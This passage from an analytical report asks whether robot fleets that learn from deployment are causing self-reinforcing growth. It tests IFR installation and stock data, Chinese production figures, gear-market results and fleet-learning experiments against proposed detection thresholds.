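| 2020 | 2.74 million | 10.7% |
| 2021 | 3.03 million | 14.9% |
| 2022 | 3.48 million | 12.2% |
| 2023 | 3.90 million | 9.7% |
| 2024 | 4.28 million | 8.9% |
| 2025 | 4.66 million | 9.1% |

Fitting the equation to these nine years gives *b* = −0.069, with a 95% range from −0.11 to −0.03. Growth has fallen by nearly five percentage points with each doubling of the stock. Between 2021 and 2024, the stock's growth rate fell every year in Asia (from 17.7% to 11.0%), the Americas (from 10.4% to 4.2%) and Europe (from 10.0% to 5.6%). China's stock grew by 28.2% in 2021 and 15.5% in 2024. The 354,000 robots installed there in 2025 could have added at most 17% to the stock. The slowdown in China may therefore have ended, but there is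 no sign of a return to earlier growth rates.

Small countries can produce false alarms. Hungary's stock grew by 5.7% in 2023 and 25.2% in 2024, an increase of about 3,300 robots, which a few large plants could account for.

The stock responds late to changes in sales, and the IFR's rising withdrawals will push *b* down until about 2029 even if sales accelerate, so the test is also worth running on growth in installations. For 2016 to 2025 this gives *b* = −0.15, with a 95% range of −0.45 to +0.16. A doubling of the stock could therefore have accompanied anything from a fall of 31 percentage points in installation growth to a rise of 11. Both ranges assume that good and bad years come independently, so the true uncertainty is larger. The installation figures show no acceleration, but they are too erratic to rule out a moderate one.

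### How long the headline figures would take

The yearly growth rates of installations from 2015 to 2025 have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the average, of 14 percentage points. Averaging three years reduces this to

14 / √3 = 8.1 points

To stand out from the decade's average of 9% with 95% confidence, growth over three years would have to average about

9 + 1.96 × 8.1 = 25% a year

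Measuring from the central baseline of 6% would lower the threshold to 22%, but ordinary booms can reach that level. Installations grew by 22% a year from 2014 to 2017, when electronics and car makers were expanding. Recoveries can be even faster. Installations grew by 38% a year for three years from their 2009 low of 60,000, so a modeller should measure growth from the previous peak to exclude the rebound.

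The figures also come out late. The IFR published the 2025 totals on 24 September 2026, almost nine months after the year ended. Some countries' figures come out sooner, but China's do not. The Robot Report noted that the IFR had a preliminary 2025 figure for the United States when it still had none for China. The IFR may also revise its totals later, as it did for 2021.

If a boom began in January 2027, the third year of data would appear in September 2030. At 25% growth a year, installations would have nearly doubled by the end of 2029. A gradual acceleration would take much longer to detect. If growth started at 6% in 2026 and rose by three percentage points every year, the three-year average would not pass 25% until 2034, and the IFR would publish that year's total in September 2035. Factories would install 2.6 million robots in 2034, more than four times as many as in 2025. In the fast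 version of the minimal model, where more new robots return data, installations grow by at most 21% a year, so they would never cross the threshold.

### A large fleet can hide a small one

Robots that learn from their work will probably make up a small part of the market at first. Suppose sales of full-size humanoids start at the 7,000 in the IFR release carried by LiveNews.co.nz and double every year, while industrial installations follow the IFR's forecast.

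| | Industrial robots | Humanoids | Both | Growth of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 603,000 | 7,000 | 610,000 | – |
| 2026 | 655,000 | 14,000 | 669,000 | 9.7% |
| 2027 | 702,000 | 28,000 | 730,000 | 9.1% |
| 2028 | 752,000 | 56,000 | 808,000 | 10.7% |
| 2029 | 806,000 | 112,000 | 918,000 | 13.6% |

Humanoid sales grow sixteenfold but are still only 12% of the total in 2029, and combined growth is no faster than in an ordinary good year. If both trends continued, humanoids would overtake industrial robots in 2033.

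Combining the fleets also produces a false acceleration, as China's growing share can in the world total. If two markets grow at constant continuous rates *g*₁ and *g*₂, and the first has a share *s* of the total, then

yearly change in total growth = *s*(1 − *s*)(*g*₁ − *g*₂)²

This can't be negative, so the acceleration test has to use one kind of robot at a time. Humanoids have too little history for the test. Counterpoint's half-yearly shipment figures grew slightly faster in the first half of 2026 than in the half-year before, while IDC's grew more slowly.

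### Earlier signs from production

China's official output figures are the fastest broad indicator. The statistics bureau published the October 2026 figure 16 days after the month ended. In the first half of 2026, China made 537,689 industrial robots, 28.0% more than a year earlier, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026). That matches the growth rate for the whole of 2025. For January to October, the rate was 32.3%, according to 王's *10月份中国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026).

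Monthly growth rates are much less reliable. Output grew by 28.1% in June and 26.0% in October, and a headline linked from 每日经济新闻's *国家统计局：10月份我国工业机器人产量同比增长26%* (2026) gives 34.6% for August. If output in 2025 was spread evenly over the months, growth in July and September 2026 must have averaged about 47% for the ten-month figure to reach 32.3%. Either production swung that much or the bureau revised its earlier figures, so the cumulative rate is the better one to follow.

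China's official count of robot output includes machines that the IFR leaves out, but it can still give an early estimate of the IFR's total. In 2025 official output grew by 28% and Chinese installations by 20%. If that eight-point gap holds in 2026, output growth of 32% implies about 440,000 installations in China. With no growth elsewhere, the world total would be about 690,000, up 14% from 2025. That would exceed the IFR's forecast of 655,000, but growth of that size would not be unusual. On the same assumptions, Chinese output would have to grow by roughly 50% for world installations to grow by 25%, so a sustained rate of 50% is a reasonable threshold for detecting a shift to self-reinforcing growth.

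Orders come earlier than output. Müller reported in 2025 that first-quarter orders had risen in Asia and North America and fallen in Europe. Installations for the year then rose in China and the United States and fell by 11% in the European Union, but they also fell in Japan, despite the rise in Asian orders. At Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, orders rose by 37% to a record 281.9 billion yen in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Chiang 2026, *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook*). Yet the company raised its forecast of annual operating profit by only about 3%, because of costs and supply bottlenecks. Customers who expect delays often order early, so some of the increase may be demand from later quarters.

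Makers of gears should see a robot boom before robot buyers do, because a robot's joints need gears before the maker can ship it. A harmonic reducer is a compact type of precision reducer. The results for 2026 vary widely:

- The Chinese maker Leaderdrive earned 46% more from harmonic reducers in the first half of the year, and analysts credited demand for industrial robots and AI-controlled machines, according to the financial site CFi.CN.
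- Revenue at its competitor Laifual (2026) rose by 80%.
- Apex Dynamics reported double-digit profit growth, led by planetary reducers, a different design, as Liao (2026), in *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers*, describes.
- China's whole market for harmonic reducers is likely to grow from 3.8 billion to 4.8 billion yuan, or by 26%, according to an estimate in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026).

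The market estimate is a better guide than individual companies' results, because companies with good results attract more attention. The estimate shows gear sales growing no faster than robot output. If gear sales across the whole market grew by 50% or more for two years, that would suggest a shift to self-reinforcing growth. Planned capacity is weaker evidence than orders, because a company can build a production line and leave it idle. For instance, the car-parts maker Longsheng Technology plans to raise its capacity from 200,000 harmonic reducers in 2026 to 500,000 in 2027, according to 中财网's *隆盛科技机器人量产提速 谐波减速器26年达20万台* (2026). Designs differ, but assuming 15 reducers per humanoid, 500,000 would be enough for about 33,000 humanoids.

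Construction time limits how quickly robot makers can respond to demand. It is also directly tied to self-reinforcing growth, because robots that could build and equip factories would shorten it. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory in China now takes at least six to nine months to build. No organisation regularly publishes construction times, so a modeller would have to collect the dates when companies start construction and ship their first products. A fall to under three months would be hard to explain with present construction methods.

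The price of a robot needs more careful interpretation. EconoTimes' *Chinese Companies Lead First-Half Humanoid Robot Revenue Rankings* (2026) gives sales of 36,000 humanoids and revenue of $540 million for the first half of 2026, or $15,000 each. AgiBot earned about twice as much per robot, so the average probably includes many small models. Even a steep fall in prices wouldn't be evidence of a data loop. At the 20% saving per doubling of production that Todd assumes, two doublings in a year would cut the cost by 36%:

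1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

Better software should make a robot more useful, so that customers buy more robots at the same price. The figure to watch is therefore sales of a single model, at a constant price, to customers who use it for work.

### Earlier signs from the robots' work

Repeat orders are a good test of whether robots are useful, because the customer has already seen them work. A research laboratory or a company that wants publicity may buy one humanoid and stop. A factory that buys ten, watches them for six months and then orders 200 has probably found that they pay for themselves. A reasonable threshold is that half of the humanoids sold to factories go to sites that already have at least 100. That was a long way off in 2025, when carmakers had at most double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants. In its release on service robots, the IFR also lists the lack of a strong business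 case as an obstacle, especially in industry.

Robot makers can see from their logs how many hours each robot works, but they don't publish comparable figures. A robot that works two shifts a day, five days a week, works about 4,200 hours a year. An average above 4,000 hours of paid work a year across a whole fleet, not just at a demonstration site, would be strong evidence that customers rely on the robots. The average should exclude hours that a data-collection centre pays for.

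Human interventions per hour measure how much human labour a robot still needs. An intervention is any occasion when a person corrects the robot, frees it or takes over by remote control. If each one takes two minutes, one person can look after three robots that need ten interventions an hour, or 240 robots that need one per eight-hour shift. Below one per shift, human attention would no longer be the main limit on the size of a fleet. Humanoids often still need remote operation, so today's rates must be far higher than that in many places. A maker can lower its rate by accepting only easy jobs, so any comparison of rates has to cover the same tasks.

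A robot that takes months of engineering to learn each new task will spread slowly, however reliable it becomes. The relevant measure is the time from a customer's request until the robot does the task at an agreed speed and error rate, including the hours people spend on demonstrations and corrections. If data from old tasks makes new ones easier, this time should fall as the fleet gains experience. A sensible threshold is learning a typical factory task in under a day, without new demonstrations by people. Published results come from laboratories, where researchers choose the tasks.

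### Does a larger fleet learn faster?

The best recent evidence on whether deploying robots improves their software comes from experiments in which several robots train one shared program. *Learning While Deploying* and the other studies below mostly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

*SOP* (2026) tested fleets of one, two and four robots, with at most 180 minutes of training. Larger fleets performed better by the end of training and reached a given level of performance sooner. The speed-up was roughly proportional to the number of robots, so four robots would need about a quarter of the time one robot needs.

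A proportional speed-up means that the total robot-hours needed stay about the same. The program learns as much from four robots working for one hour as from one robot working for four. This is encouraging for a flywheel, because a large fleet can gather experience quickly with little waste. But it doesn't show that each robot-hour becomes more valuable as the fleet grows. *SOP* suggests that several robots provide more varied experience, which would explain the larger fleet's better final performance. In 180 minutes, however, four robots also collect 12 robot-hours of data, compared with 3 for one robot, so the larger fleet may have done better simply because it had more data.

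*Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a full version of the loop, in which the system updates the model with both records from working robots and data that people collected earlier. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), both this system and *SOP* still learn partly from human interventions.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* uses no additional expert corrections and trains with fleets of up to 96 robots, 24 times as many as *SOP*. It keeps the collection time per robot the same, so a larger fleet always produces more data. This is a fair imitation of a company selling more robots. To find out whether variety matters as well as quantity, researchers would also need to compare 96 robots working for an hour with four robots working for 24 hours.

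None of these experiments lasts long enough to show whether the gains continue. Machine-learning errors often fall along a curve like

error rate = *c* × *H*^(−*α*)

where *H* is total robot-hours, *c* is a constant and *α* measures how much the data helps. Raising a robot's success rate from 90% to 99% means cutting its errors to a tenth. If *α* is 0.5, this takes 100 times as many hours, and if *α* is 0.25, it takes 10,000 times as many.

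| | Hours needed | Years if total hours double every year | Years if total hours grow by 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.5 | 100 times | 7 | 53 |
| *α* = 0.25 | 10,000 times | 13 | 107 |

A small difference in the learning curve can therefore determine whether a flywheel matters within a planning horizon. With *α* at 0.5, each doubling of hours cuts errors by about 30%. A maker that showed gains of that size over several doublings, on customers' own tasks, would provide the most direct evidence of the data link so far. The library robot's gains levelled off early, which is a reason to doubt that such gains continue automatically.

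Better performance must also lead to more sales. If a 1% fall in the error rate raises sales by *η*%, the strength of the feedback in the minimal model is

*φ* = *α* × *η*

With *α* at 0.5, growth would keep accelerating only if *η* were at least 2. Laboratory experiments can measure *α*, but estimating *η* requires sales records, which none of these studies has. Purchases may also rise unevenly with the success rate, since a factory might buy no robots at 95% and hundreds at 99.9%.

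### Other explanations for a boom

Even a clear acceleration could have an ordinary cause. These are the main candidates:

| Cause | What it would look like | How to tell it apart from a data loop |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | A jump in the countries and product classes that qualify | Sales of robots that don't learn rise too, and fall when the support ends |
| Stockpiling | Shipments rise faster than robots at work | Hours worked don't rise with shipments |
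| Investment by car or electronics makers | A few industries account for the growth | Growth disappears when those industries are left out |
| Cheaper production | Prices fall as total output rises | Sales don't rise at a fixed price |
| AI progress from other sources | Robots from many makers improve at the same time | Makers with small fleets improve as fast as makers with large ones |

Brazil is an example of an industry cycle. Its installations rose by 38% in 2025, to almost 4,300, while those in its car industry rose by 212%, to almost 2,100. The car industry installed about 1,400 more robots than the year before, but the whole country installed only about 1,200 more, so the other industries together installed fewer. IFR thinks investment by Chinese carmakers was the most likely cause of the car industry's increase. China has large swings too. Popa reports that installations in its textile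 industry fell by 92% in 2025.

Demand from electronics makers may explain part of this year's rise in Chinese robot output, and that demand doesn't depend on data from robots. Electronics makers bought 96,400 robots in China in 2025, more than any other industry. In the first half of 2026, Chinese output of integrated circuits grew by 23.1%, while output of motor vehicles fell by 3.9%.

Delayed orders can create a peak just as stockpiling can. Müller explains that European installations reached a record 92,393 in 2023 because factories completed projects that supply problems had held up. Installations fell by 8% the next year. There is little sign of a general build-up of unsold goods in China in 2026. Companies across all industries sold 95.8% of the value of their output in the first half, slightly more than a year earlier, but the bureau doesn't publish the ratio for robot makers.

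The effects of government policy are harder to separate from those of a data loop, because policy can support both robot sales and robot software. China's current Five-Year Plan, for instance, also directs AI research towards physical applications, according to the IFR. Sales could therefore rise while software improves, even if neither affected the other.

The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is AI progress that doesn't come from the robot fleet. *Learning While Deploying* points out that vision-language-action models get much of their ability from large datasets that researchers assembled before deployment. Better base models, simulation or video of people at work could make every maker's robots more useful in the same year. Growth would then accelerate as the fleet expanded, and *b* would be positive, even though the fleet did not cause the acceleration.

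Makers could settle this with an experiment. A company would train two versions of its software that differ only in whether they use data from customers' robots. It would then assign them at random to similar sites and compare errors, interventions and later orders. Without such an experiment, the best substitute is to compare companies over time:

effect of fleet data = improvement of makers with large fleets − improvement of makers with small fleets

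This works only if the two groups have similar access to AI models, engineers and money. Large makers usually have more of all three, so the comparison would tend to exaggerate the effect.

### Fast growth without a data loop

Other industries have grown much faster than industrial robotics without learning from the products they had sold. The growth rates here are averages over the periods shown.

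| Case | Increase | Yearly growth | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| American military aircraft, 1940–1944 | From about 6,000 to 96,000 a year | 100% | Government orders, new plants and converted car factories |
| Electric cars worldwide, 2019–2022 | From about 2 million to 10 million a year | 70% | Subsidies, emissions rules, cheaper batteries and more models |
| Solar panels worldwide, 2020–2024 | From about 140 to 600 gigawatts a year | 44% | Falling costs, government support and Chinese investment |
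| Industrial robots in China, 2011–2023 | From about 23,000 to 276,000 a year | 23% | Growth in electronics and car making, and government support |

The last row uses the twelvefold increase reported in IntelliNews' *New industrial robots installed per year*. Almost all of those robots ran programs that engineers had written.

Electric car sales would also have passed a simple acceleration test for a while. Worldwide sales grew by less than 10% in 2019, about 40% in 2020 and more than 100% in 2021, according to International Energy Agency figures. By 2024 growth had slowed to about 25%. Robot installations in China rose by 41% in 2016 and 61% in 2017, then fell slightly in 2018. In both cases, extrapolating the rising growth rates would soon have produced impossible numbers.

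American aircraft production shows how quickly a determined government can expand a difficult kind of manufacturing. Output roughly tripled in 1941, but it grew by only about 12% in 1944 as the programme approached its goals, and it collapsed when the war ended. Growth in solar panel and electric car production has slowed as well. China's statistics bureau reported that the country's solar cell output in the first half of 2026 was 14.2% lower than a year earlier, while output of electric and other new energy vehicles grew by only 6.0%.

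These cases suggest that two or three years of rising growth rates are too few to show a shift to self-reinforcing growth. Sales of electric cars roughly tripled, a little over one and a half doublings, before their growth rate began to fall. If a robot fleet's growth rate kept rising through three doublings of the fleet, the rise would be much harder to explain by a temporary push, though a long run of AI progress could still cause it.

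### Present readings

If a data loop starts, errors and interventions should fall first. Robots would then work longer hours and customers would place repeat orders. Gear orders and robot output would rise next, and the IFR's totals would rise last. A boom in output without a change in the robots' work probably has another cause. The readings below are the latest available in early December 2026, and the thresholds are mostly judgements, except the 25% for installations.

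| Sign | Threshold | Latest reading | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from fleet data | Errors fall by 30% with each doubling of robot-hours, on customers' tasks | Faster learning with up to four robots in an experiment | Not shown outside experiments |
| Time to learn a new task | Under a day, without new demonstrations | Hours in experiments, partly with human corrections | Not shown in factories |
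| Human interventions | Fewer than one in an eight-hour shift | Humanoids often need remote operation | No |
| Hours worked per robot | 4,000 paid hours a year | No comparable figures | Unknown |
| Repeat orders | Half of factory humanoids go to sites with at least 100 | Carmakers had fewer than 100 per plant in 2025 | No |
| Price per robot | Sales for useful work keep doubling at a fixed price | About $15,000 to $30,000 per humanoid, for different mixes of models | Unknown |
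| Factory build time | Under three months | At least six to nine months in China | No |
| Gear market | 50% growth for two years | 26% expected in China in 2026 | No |
| Chinese robot output | 50% growth, sustained | 32.3% in January to October 2026 | No |
| World installations | 25% a year for three years | 2.9% a year from 2022 to 2025 | No |
| Industrial stock | *b* above zero through three doublings | *b* = −0.07 for 2017 to 2025 | No |
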